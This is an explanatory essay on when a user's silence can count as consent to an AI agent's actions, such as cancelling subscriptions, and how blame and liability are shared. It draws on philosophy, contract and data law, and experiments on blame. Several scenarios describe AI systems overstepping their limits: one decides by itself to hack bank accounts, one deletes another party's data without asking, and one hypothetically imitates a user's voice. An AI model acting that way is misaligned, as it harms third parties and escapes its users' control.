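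The condition that refusing must not have grave consequences will rarely matter for a video subscription. It could matter if the only way to refuse an action is to stop using the agent. Most people could manage without one, but a blind person who relies on an agent for shopping may not be able to refuse if that means losing it.

### Agreeing to an arrangement

Simmons waives his conditions in one case, when the person confirms that they mean their silence as consent. A user could do this in advance by telling the agent, "If I don't answer within two days, go ahead." Suppose she then spends a week in hospital and the agent cancels a subscription. Her silence that week is no evidence of her wishes, but she did consent to the arrangement under which the agent acted. People often give this kind of general consent. Simmons's examples include letting a friend handle one's financial affairs, which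 would be pointless if the friend needed fresh permission for every payment.

General consent covers only what the user could reasonably have understood it to cover, so an instruction to cancel unused subscriptions doesn't extend to a health insurance policy on which the user has never made a claim. It also covers only matters that are the user's to decide. Simmons describes consent as giving someone a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A user can let an agent read her own messages, but she can't give it permission to read her partner's.

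The user must also have agreed to the arrangement itself. If the agent acts on silence because its developer made that the default, it is inferring consent to the cancellation from the user's silence, and consent to the arrangement from an earlier silence.

Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. Simmons thinks it requires an intention to hand over a right, but someone who presses "start" on a subscription agent may only intend to save money. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a rival view that requires only certain beliefs. For Raz, a person consents by any action or omission that they believe will change what someone else may or must do. They must also believe that it will have this effect because they hold that belief, and that observers will understand this. His example is someone who enters a park after being told that all visitors must obey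 its rules. They may only want to enjoy themselves, but they know that entering commits them to the rules.

Raz's view seems to fit software better, since people rarely install a program in order to grant rights. On his account, a user who knows that "start" lets the agent act when they stay silent can consent by pressing it, even if they pressed it for another reason. But a user who has no idea what "start" permits hasn't consented on either view.

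### Predicting what someone would want

Consent is different from approval. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* explains that a board member who dislikes a proposed Tuesday meeting, but stays silent to avoid the embarrassment of being the only objector, has still consented to it. A member who would love to meet on Tuesday but left the room before the announcement has not consented.

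Simmons therefore separates signs of consent from behaviour that only suggests a person would consent if asked. Suppose a user emails a friend to complain that she is still paying for a video service she never watches. An agent that reads this email has excellent evidence that she would want to cancel. But she was writing to her friend and hasn't given the agent permission to do anything.

Accepting benefits isn't consent. John Locke argued that even travelling on a country's roads counts as tacit consent to its government. Simmons replies that travellers usually don't intend to consent, and that if they do owe the government something, the reason must be fairness or gratitude. Similarly, enjoying the money saved by earlier cancellations doesn't mean a user has agreed to the next one.

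The difference between a user's agreement and an agent's guess about her wishes matters most when an action turns out badly. A user who agreed to a cancellation authorised it, even if she later regrets it. If the agent guessed that she wanted it and was wrong, she did not authorise it, and the developer's only defence is that the guess was likely to be right.

### The case for presumed consent

Under *presumed consent*, an institution treats people as having agreed unless they object, as opt-out countries do with organ donation. The best argument for it is that every default decides for some people who haven't spoken, so we should choose the one that is wrong for the fewest people. If people's answers when they have to choose reflect what they want, the consent rate in Johnson and Goldstein's donor experiment was off by 3 percentage points under the opt-out default and by 37 points under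 the opt-in default.

The argument for treating silence as consent is stronger when nobody can ask the person. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because almost everyone would want them to, and because waiting for an answer could kill the patient.

One objection is that none of this is consent, because predicting what most people want doesn't give us any one person's permission. Simmons notes a similar problem in the history of political philosophy, where writers who insisted that only personal consent could bind people also said that a majority could bind everyone else. In the subscription example, 90 percent of users wanted to cancel, but they had no authority to give up the other 10 percent's old prices.

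Critics can also argue that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Taking organs from someone who would have refused seems worse than failing to take them from someone who would have agreed, because only the first interferes with the person's body. Likewise, an agent that wrongly cancels a subscription has interfered with the user's affairs, whereas the merchant would have renewed it even if there were no agent. This is a reason to require a higher probability that the user would agree before acting, but it can't justify ignoring people who keep paying for subscriptions they would want cancelled.

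A third worry is that the company presuming consent may profit from it. If it is paid for each cancellation, it has an incentive to overestimate how many users want one.

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a broader notion of tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. He proposes it for governments, whose citizens have years to protest. It is less convincing for a subscriber who has three days to object and may not have seen the message.

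Presuming consent is easiest to defend when the person can't be reached, delay would do real harm, and someone can reverse the action. When a user ignores a message about a $10 charge, at most some of these conditions hold. The developer may still be right to cancel because doing so helps most users at little risk to the rest, but calling this consent hides that justification.

### Silence in contract law

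Courts have long refused to let one person turn another's silence into a contract. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse for £30 15s and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard no more. The nephew wanted to sell and told Bindley, an auctioneer, to keep the horse out of a coming sale, but he never answered the letter. Bindley sold the horse by mistake, and the uncle sued him. The uncle lost because his nephew hadn't communicated his acceptance, and the uncle couldn't force him to choose between replying and being bound.

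The UN convention on international sales of goods (1980), which mainly covers trade between businesses, has the same starting point. Under Article 18, silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance". The words "in itself" mean that silence can still count as acceptance when combined with other facts, such as an established practice between the two businesses.

Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, lists the main exceptions. Silence can be acceptance in these situations:

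- Someone takes the benefit of services that they could have refused, with reason to know that the other party expected payment.
- The party making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the silent party intends to accept.
- Because of previous dealings or for some other reason, it is reasonable to expect the silent party to speak up if they don't want to accept.

The nephew might have been bound under the second exception, since he intended to sell. An American case, *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), illustrates the third. A whip maker had accepted and paid for four or five shipments of eelskins from a supplier. It kept the next shipment for months without responding, and the court held that this silence could amount to acceptance.

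Twelve approvals don't necessarily let an agent stop asking, because the practice between the agent and its user is that the agent asks and the user answers. If the thirteenth question gets no reply, the user has departed from that practice, so past dealings give the agent less reason to read the silence as a "yes". The whip company's case also differs because the company was holding someone else's goods, which made it fair to expect a reply.

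### Pre-ticked boxes

European data law is stricter still. Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery in Germany, showed entrants a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies to track them for advertising unless they unticked it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent. Consent requires active behaviour, and nobody can tell whether a person who left the box ticked had read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, likewise excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

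The court's reasoning fits the evidence from the cookie-banner experiment, where most people misunderstood what closing a banner did. It goes further than Simmons, because even a user who read the text and was happy to leave the box ticked hasn't legally consented. That drawback seems acceptable, because companies can't exploit the rule by claiming to know why people did nothing.

The GDPR doesn't require consent for every use of data. A company can sometimes rely on another legal basis, such as its "legitimate interests", if these outweigh the effect on the person. People can object, but if they stay silent the company may continue. A developer whose agent reads a user's data therefore needs to know which basis the developer is relying on, because silence allows the use under legitimate interests but doesn't count as consent.

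### Subscriptions that renew on silence

American law lets a seller charge a customer who says nothing, provided the customer agreed to this at the start. In a subscription, that agreement covers each renewal. Canadian cable companies tried billing customers without this initial agreement in 1995, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining negative option billing*. They added a package of channels to customers' existing service and billed everyone who didn't refuse. Canada banned the practice in 1999.

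The oldest federal rule on these offers in the United States dates from 1973 and covers plans like book clubs, which announce a selection and ship it unless the member declines. Sellers must explain how to decline and give members at least ten days to do so. These requirements come close to Simmons's conditions, but the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) cites a staff estimate that only 25 sellers were subject to them in 2024.

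Most online subscriptions fall under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. Before charging anyone, a seller must clearly disclose the terms and obtain the customer's "express informed consent". It must also provide a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA doesn't require a reminder before each renewal, though some states do. A customer who signed up knowingly and then forgot has therefore legally consented, even if they wouldn't sign up again today. Card networks fill part of this gap. Rijo reports that Visa requires merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

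In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court objected only to the FTC's procedure, which had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. In March 2026 the agency began again by asking for public comments, which could lead to a new proposal, narrower amendments or nothing (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026).

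The 2024 rule was still not in effect in May 2026, and the FTC was relying on ROSCA and its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). It continued to do so on October 2, when it and two states sued a contact lens retailer, alleging among other things that the company hadn't properly disclosed how to cancel automatic refills, according to the law firm Wiley's *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. Since October 1, New York City has also required that subscriptions be as easy to cancel as to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*.

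These rules restrict sellers. They would apply if the subscription agent's own free trial turned into a paid plan, but they don't settle whether the agent may treat the user's silence as permission to cancel another company's service.

### When a platform opts out for its users

In the cases so far, one party wanted to treat another's silence as consent, but a default can also record a refusal on someone's behalf. EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which may include training AI models, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. Website owners can do so in robots.txt, a small file of instructions for programs that collect web pages. But the company that hosts a website often writes this file, so it may refuse on behalf of an owner who has done nothing.

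In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. To see who had written the opt-outs, Lawenda compared each site's file with the templates that platforms use. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78 percent of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71 percent in Slovakia, and 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries.

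The share of a platform's sites that opt out depends heavily on the starting setting.

| Platform or service | Starting setting | Share of its sites that opt out this way |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Opted out | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | Opted out | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner must switch it on | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.2% |

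Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that 23 gained the same opt-out line between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet made one change for all of them. This evidence is observational, and owners who dislike AI training might prefer certain platforms, but that preference can't explain how quickly the opt-outs appeared. Only about 1 percent of Shoptet's shops had a line permitting every use.

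The highest percentages probably overstate the role of platforms. Lawenda took the websites from Common Crawl, a public web archive that leaves out most sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, platform defaults accounted for 30 percent of opt-outs rather than 71 percent.

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent", although a shop owner who has never heard of the setting hasn't delegated anything. It is an open question whether the law treats such a default as the rightholder's decision. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court attributed an image agency's opt-out to the photographer whose pictures it licensed. A shop platform could argue that it, too, acts for its customers under a contract. But an image agency manages the rights to photographs, while a shop platform mainly provides software, and the photographs in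 a shop may belong to the manufacturers of the goods. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for September 3, 2026, and hadn't ruled by October.

Colorado is stricter about a similar signal, which browsers can send to ask websites not to sell a person's data. This signal is legally binding, but preinstalled software generally can't send it by default because the request must reflect the person's own "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice".

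By that standard, most shop owners who never saw Shoptet's setting didn't consent to opting out of AI training, because they fail Simmons's first condition. But if courts disregard the opt-out for that reason, developers may copy the shops' pages, and the owners didn't consent to that either. We therefore can't determine the right default by asking whether the owners consented. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, as with the silent users of the subscription agent.

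Lawenda describes three options for platforms. They can opt owners out and tell them how to change the setting, ask them when they set up the site, or leave the choice entirely to them. Few owners act under the last option. Asking during setup gives the best evidence that an owner actually decided. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether to block AI crawlers. Owners who opened their shops years ago won't see a question at sign-up, so a platform would have to write to them, and many wouldn't reply.

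## How people assign blame for unstopped actions

Other people may blame a user for failing to stop an agent, even if her silence wasn't consent. Suppose the subscription agent tells the user it will cancel a video service unless she objects. She doesn't reply, and her partner loses a service he watches every evening. He could blame her for not answering, the agent for cancelling, or the company for building an agent that acts on silence.

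### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested this with scenarios in which the act and the omission had the same motives and consequences. In one, a tennis player thinks he can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. He knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing, and he either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Lendl orders it. People often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act. *Omission bias*, a preregistered experiment with 313 people, replicated one of the original results.

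It's less clear whether people are responding to the omission itself or to something that usually comes with it, such as a difference in intention. Someone who poisons a drink almost certainly means harm, while someone who fails to hand over the antidote may have panicked. But intention can't be the whole explanation, because people judge the poisoner more harshly even when researchers carefully control for it, according to *The omission strategy*.

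Another possible explanation is that people don't see omissions as causes. Spranca and colleagues found that people who judged omissions more leniently also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes. If John keeps quiet, Lendl eats the dressing just as he would have if John had stayed at home, so people may be lenient because they think John changed nothing. Or they may first decide that John isn't so bad and then deny that he caused the illness. We can't tell from the correlation which judgment comes first.

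Doing nothing usually leaves things as they were, so a preference for the status quo could look like leniency towards omissions. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied action and change separately. People always judged an act that led to the worse of two outcomes more harshly than an omission that led to the same outcome. For the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed.

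Blame also depends on duty. Most of us would blame a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown far more than a sunbather who did the same, even though both only failed to act. People may therefore be lenient towards omissions only when whoever failed to act had no special duty to step in.

These differences affect how people might judge an agent's user, because the default determines whether she acts or omits.

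| Design and response | What the agent does | What the user does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-unless-stopped, no reply | Cancels | Fails to object | Someone loses a service they wanted |
| Ask-first, user approves | Cancels | Approves | Someone loses a service they wanted |
| Ask-first, no reply | Nothing | Fails to approve | The user pays for a service nobody wants |

If the usual pattern holds, people will blame the user more for approving a bad cancellation than for allowing one by not replying, although she could have prevented either with one reply. This is partly justified, because an approval shows that she saw the prompt and silence doesn't. But a user who reads the notice and deliberately lets the deadline pass knows as much as one who clicks "approve".

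*The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions because others judge omissions less harshly than actions. For example, a user who resents paying for her partner's sports channel could say nothing before the agent's deadline and then tell him, truthfully, that the agent cancelled it.

### An AI that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a fictional crime. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. The table shows the average ratings for several versions of the story.

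| Version | Participants | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 45 | 78 | – |
| The same, but the user wants the money for a political campaign | 56 | 50 | 74 | – |
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 54 | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 49 | 73 | – |
| User asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised, developer did too little safety testing | 78 | 36 | 68 | 82 |
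| User tells the AI to hack the bank, developer knew it could help with such attacks | 81 | 88 | 49 | 78 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had decided on the crime, but they were harder on people than on machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown decided to rob the bank, participants gave Brown 94 points for the same decision for which they had given the AI 74.

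The version with the unsupervised AI comes closest to a passive user's situation. Brown makes his request and goes grocery shopping, although the developer says it expects users to supervise the system continuously. Even so, he received a blame rating of 36, compared with 50 in the campaign version, which mentions neither a developer nor his absence. The AI's rating didn't change detectably.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer draws blame away from the user but not from the AI. The evidence for this is fairly weak. They recruited participants for the two studies separately, and the average age was about 38 in one and 46 in the other. The version with the developer also leaves out the political campaign, and in the first study Brown's blame was only 45 without the campaign. The fall in his blame from 50 to 36 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and their analysis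 found no clear sign that his rating had changed more than the AI's. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer didn't reduce his blame at all.

A further version mentions no developer, but describes the AI as a language model that plans and a separate tool that carries out the plan. Brown's blame fell to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. People may blame the user less simply because a story contains more parties who could be at fault, rather than because the developer was negligent.

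### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An AI system can't pay compensation, and courts can't hold it liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested how learning this affects the share of fault people assign to the AI. In their experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four fictional accidents.

In one accident, a restaurant owner gives an agent the password to a server and tells it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of the data belongs to a neighbour's electronics shop, which loses $100,000. In another accident, an AI company trains its system on users' files unless they opt out. An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel without opting out, other users extract long passages, and the author loses his book deal.

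The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Just over a third gave the AI some of it in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 percent for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the novel now disagreed:

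| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire share to the deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C reduced the deployer's share and put more of the fault on the author and the editor.

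Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that shifts from the AI to the victim or the user. This happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. Fault shifted to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. But the shares had to total 100 percent, so jurors like B count as leaking blame even though they kept the other parties' shares in the same proportion. If we count only increases beyond that proportional adjustment, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments.

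The better count depends on what we think the AI's share represents. If an agent's mistake is its deployer's mistake, the whole share should go to the deployer, and most jurors who blamed the AI got this wrong. If the AI is more like a separate wrongdoer who can't pay, Juror B's answer is reasonable and the problem is much smaller. On either count, some of the fault went to people who hadn't made the agent and didn't control how it worked.

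The experiment also supports the idea that duty affects blame. It draws on the *path model of blame*, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone contributed to it, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it. Jurors answered yes or no to questions about each factor. Among parties who had contributed unintentionally, those with more of the other two factors (obligation and ability to prevent the harm) received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent expected if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

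Three days' warning of a cancellation gives users a chance to prevent it that they wouldn't otherwise have. This is better for users, but it may also increase the blame that falls on those who stay silent.

None of these experiments varies the default itself. The agent in the server case never asks before deleting, and the AI company always relies on an opt-out. We don't know whether people would blame the restaurant owner more if he had approved the deletion than if he had ignored a notice about it. An experiment could settle this by keeping the deletion and loss the same and varying only whether the agent needs approval or proceeds unless stopped, and whether the owner had read the message. For now, the prediction that people will blame silence less than approval is an extrapolation from studies that don't involve agents.

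### Measuring an overseer's influence

Ratings of blame can't tell us how much difference an overseer actually made. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* the action the person chooses. If the person has the final say, their share of causal responsibility is

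Resp = H(*X*|*Y*)/H(*X*) = [H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*)]/H(*X*)

Here H stands for entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

H(*X*|*Y*) is the unpredictability that remains in the person's choices once we know what the machine recommended, and H(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the choices and recommendations together. The score is 0 if the recommendations determine the choices, and 1 if the choices are unrelated to them.

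Suppose an agent reviews 100 subscriptions and recommends cancelling 50 and keeping 50. An overseer who follows every recommendation also cancels 50 and keeps 50, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the recommendations can predict all of these choices, so H(*X*|*Y*) is 0 and the overseer's score is 0.

If the overseer vetoes 10 of the 50 recommended cancellations and follows the other recommendations, 40 subscriptions are cancelled and H(*X*) is 0.971 bits. The overseer's choices are still perfectly predictable when the agent recommends "keep". When it recommends "cancel", the overseer has a one-in-five chance of vetoing, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The agent recommends "cancel" for half the subscriptions, so H(*X*|*Y*) is 0.361 bits, and the score is 0.361/0.971, or about 37 percent.

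The score measures influence rather than good judgment. An overseer who picked the ten vetoes at random would also score 37 percent. Someone who carefully checked all 100 recommendations and agreed with each one would score 0, as would someone who approved them unread. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't determine who is responsible for a particular cancellation.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that identifies targets. In one design the system fires only if the operator authorises it, and in another it fires unless the operator aborts. They point out that both can give the operator the same score, because the model accounts for what the operator decides but not for whether carrying out the decision requires action. This holds only if the operator makes the same decisions under both designs.

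A passive user's score depends on the default. Suppose a user wants all 50 recommended cancellations but replies "yes" to only 15 and overlooks the rest. The same formula, applied to the outcomes, gives her 72 percent under ask-first, where 15 cancellations go ahead, and 0 under act-unless-stopped, where all 50 do. She behaves identically in both cases. Her score under ask-first is high because her silence blocks 35 cancellations she wanted.

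In the weapon example, the operator's share falls as the machine improves. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator who shares the designers' priorities has a score below 20 percent. This operator can overrule the machine at any time but rarely has a good reason to, so requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person has much influence.

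### Blaming an operator who followed the machine

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, compared this measure with people's opinions at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. The sensors raise about 144 alerts a day, and about one a month is false. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production.

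Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90 percent of the time. Even if an operator thinks a container is full, an alert means there is a 99.8 percent chance that it's empty. Checking would then waste about 748 shekels on average, while flushing would cost about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a score of 0.

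The researchers asked five employees how responsible an operator was in a case where he obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One of them, a control-room operator, assigned him little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him highly or fully responsible. In another case, an operator doubted an alert and went to check, but the container was empty. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

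Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and compare them to the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But the managers may have had a better reason, because a policy that is best on average can still be wrong when someone nearby knows more. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container only half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. This made the alert much more suspicious than an average one, and the supervisor said the operator should have called him.

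### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people can be blamed for what an automated system did even when they had little control over it. She introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for such cases after studying several well-known accidents and their media coverage. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, as the ethnography organisation EPIC describes it, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

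The driver of a partly automated car must watch the road constantly and remains legally responsible, although the car does most of the driving. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator, programming the car to steer towards a motorcyclist without warning so that only the driver could prevent a crash. They cite earlier research showing that people feel less in control of an action as automation increases, and are less willing to accept moral responsibility for an action they feel they didn't cause. A driver may therefore feel blameless for a crash that others blame on them.

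Approval prompts can put an agent's user in the same position. The company can blame her for clicking "approve", even though most testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved dangerous commands.

One reply is that a person who accepted the task of watching has a duty to watch. Douer and Meyer distinguish *causal responsibility*, which their score measures, from *role responsibility*, which comes from a person's assigned duties. A lifeguard who never looks up from his phone has no influence on what happens in the pool, and we blame him for that. By the same reasoning, an overseer who approves everything unread can't use a score of 0 as an excuse. The designers may also be at fault for relying on someone so inattentive, but the overseer is still to blame.

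Blaming a person for not stopping an action is convincing only if they could realistically do the job of checking. Nobody can carefully read five hundred prompts a day, for example. If a company knows that most people fail at a task and still makes safety depend on it, the company deserves much of the blame for the failures.

The person must also have taken on the job of supervising. The operator at the cheese factory did, and so does a driver who switches on partial automation after learning that it needs supervision. Someone who installs a subscription agent usually does so to avoid watching her subscriptions. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have rejected the developer's expectation that Brown would supervise the AI continuously. They gave the developer 82 points of blame and Brown 36, though the developer had also neglected its safety tests.

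## Who is answerable for a default action

Suppose the subscription agent messages a user on Monday, hears nothing, and cancels her video service on Thursday. She wanted to keep it, and rejoining at the current price will cost her $200 more. "Responsible" can mean at least four things here. Someone *causes* the loss if it wouldn't have happened without them, which is true of the developer, the deployer, the silent user and even the merchant that withdrew the old price. Someone is *blameworthy* if they did wrong without a good excuse. Someone is *answerable* if they owe the user an account of what happened and why, and *liable* if they have to pay for the loss.

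A party can be responsible in one of these senses without the others. A user who stayed silent because she was in hospital helped cause the loss but isn't to blame for it. A deployer whose careful tests missed a rare mistake may also be blameless but still owes her an explanation. An insurer may have to pay for a loss it had no part in.

### Control, knowledge, benefit and prevention

Control matters most for blame, since it's unfair to blame people for what they couldn't influence. The developer controls how well the model reads messages and card statements. The deployer usually controls the default, the wording of the notice and the length of the objection window. The user controls her reply and any settings she knows about.

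*Knowledge* also matters for blame, but it matters more for answerability, because only someone who knows what happened can explain it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that companies that provide AI systems should bear more liability than those that operate them, because the providers know how they tested a system and what data they trained it on. But the user knows that she pays an old price and watches the service every weekend, which the companies may not know.

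If someone *benefits* from a default action, that is a reason to make them pay for its mistakes. If a company earns a fee from every cancellation, it seems fair that it should cover the cost of the mistaken ones. But the user also benefits when the agent stops unwanted charges.

The last ground is *ease of prevention*. Making the party that can most easily prevent the harm pay for it gives that party a reason to prevent it, whether or not it did anything wrong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". The user seems to fit that description because replying "keep" takes her a second, but only if she saw the message. The deployer could protect every user with an old price at once by having the agent ask before it cancels any plan that costs less than the current price.

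### Three versions of the same cancellation

These grounds apply differently depending on how the agent came to act on the user's silence. In each case below, the user loses $200 after failing to answer.

| Ground | The agent came set to act unless stopped | The user switched it from ask-first | The company switched it from ask-first after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the default | Deployer | User | Deployer |
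| Knowledge of the risk | Mostly the deployer | Both, if the settings page explained it | Mostly the deployer |
| Benefit | Both | Both | Both |
| Cheapest prevention | Deployer, by checking for old prices | Deployer, or the user by exempting this service | Deployer, by leaving the setting alone until the user agrees |

With the factory default, the deployer is answerable on most of the grounds. The user had little control over a setting she'd never heard of, even though the deployer could reply that she was free to change it. If she read Monday's message and deliberately let the deadline pass, she is mostly answerable for the loss, because she knew what would happen and could have stopped it with one word.

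A user who switched the agent to act-unless-stopped has accepted the ordinary risks of that design, such as missing a message while she is busy, but not every mistake the deployer might make. If the agent sent its notice to an address she closed last year, or misread the date she last watched something, the fault lies in work she doesn't control. The deployer may also still be the cheapest cost avoider, since it can add a check for old prices far more easily than each user can remember which of her plans have them.

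The company's position is weakest when it changed the default itself. It gave the user an agent that asked before acting, then took her failure to answer a notice as permission for the agent to act whenever she didn't answer. It could have left existing users on the old setting until they chose the new one. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, the change applied to new sessions for people who had kept the old default without choosing it. Changing a default without the user's answer is easier to defend when the new setting is clearly safer. For example, a company that discovers its agent is cancelling plans by mistake should immediately switch everyone to a setting where the agent asks first.

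### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument for this *responsibility gap* runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
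3. We therefore can't fairly hold the maker or the operator responsible for actions that result from this learning.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Many of today's agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but their behaviour depends on everything they read, so the second premise still partly holds. Suppose the user once joked in an email that she'd cancel all her subscriptions if she had the energy. The agent takes this as evidence that she wants to cancel, though nobody at the company wrote a rule telling it to.

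One reply is that setting the default was itself an act, and someone is accountable for it. The deployer knew that many users wouldn't answer, that the agent would sometimes misjudge what they wanted, and that under act-unless-stopped it would then cancel things they wanted to keep, even though nobody could predict that it would misread this particular joke. Similarly, we hold an airline that oversells a flight responsible for leaving someone behind, even though it can't predict which passenger that will be. The first premise is plausible only if it requires people to foresee the kind of harm, and the second is true mostly of the details of the harm.

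This reply works less well when an agent takes a kind of action nobody imagined, such as phoning the merchant and imitating the user's voice. The deployer may still be to blame for releasing an agent it knew to be unpredictable, but that is blame for taking a risk, and it may be mild even when the harm is severe. Some of the gap in blame may therefore remain.

A second reply is that people can assign duties in advance, whoever is later at fault. The law has long made people who keep tigers pay for the injuries their tigers cause, however careful the keepers were. A deployer could similarly take on the duty to explain every disputed cancellation and refund the mistaken ones. It can explain why it chose the default, when it sent the notice and what it recorded, even though it may not be able to explain why the model misread the joke.

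Matthias could object that this makes people pay for things they didn't control, the unfairness he was worried about. That objection is strong when the duty falls on someone who gains little and has little control over the risk, like the operators Elish described. It's weaker for a company that chose to sell the agent, can insure against its mistakes and can spread the cost across its customers. A company can also be required to pay without being judged to have done wrong. Assigning duties in advance can therefore close the gaps in explanation and payment, even if it can't make anyone deserve blame.

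### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts for another person, the *principal*, and can make contracts that bind them. The American Restatement (Third) of Agency, quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control. Software isn't a person, so it can't be an agent or a principal. American lawyers have traditionally treated a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to Colligan Law's *AI developer deployer liabilities*.

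The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* also gives practical reasons for this. An AI system has no assets to pay damages with and no licence to lose, so the penalties that keep human agents honest don't work on it. It also follows instructions from several parties, including the companies that trained and configured it, and their instructions can override what the user wants. The paper suggests that the provider could count as the user's agent instead if it took full responsibility for what its software does.

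That arrangement would help passive users. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, take reasonable care, and pass on relevant facts. If the company behind the subscription agent had these duties, it would have to disclose that it earns a fee from each cancellation, and probably warn the user that she was about to lose an old price. But *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that contracts can change these duties, and that providers often use their terms of service to limit users' remedies.

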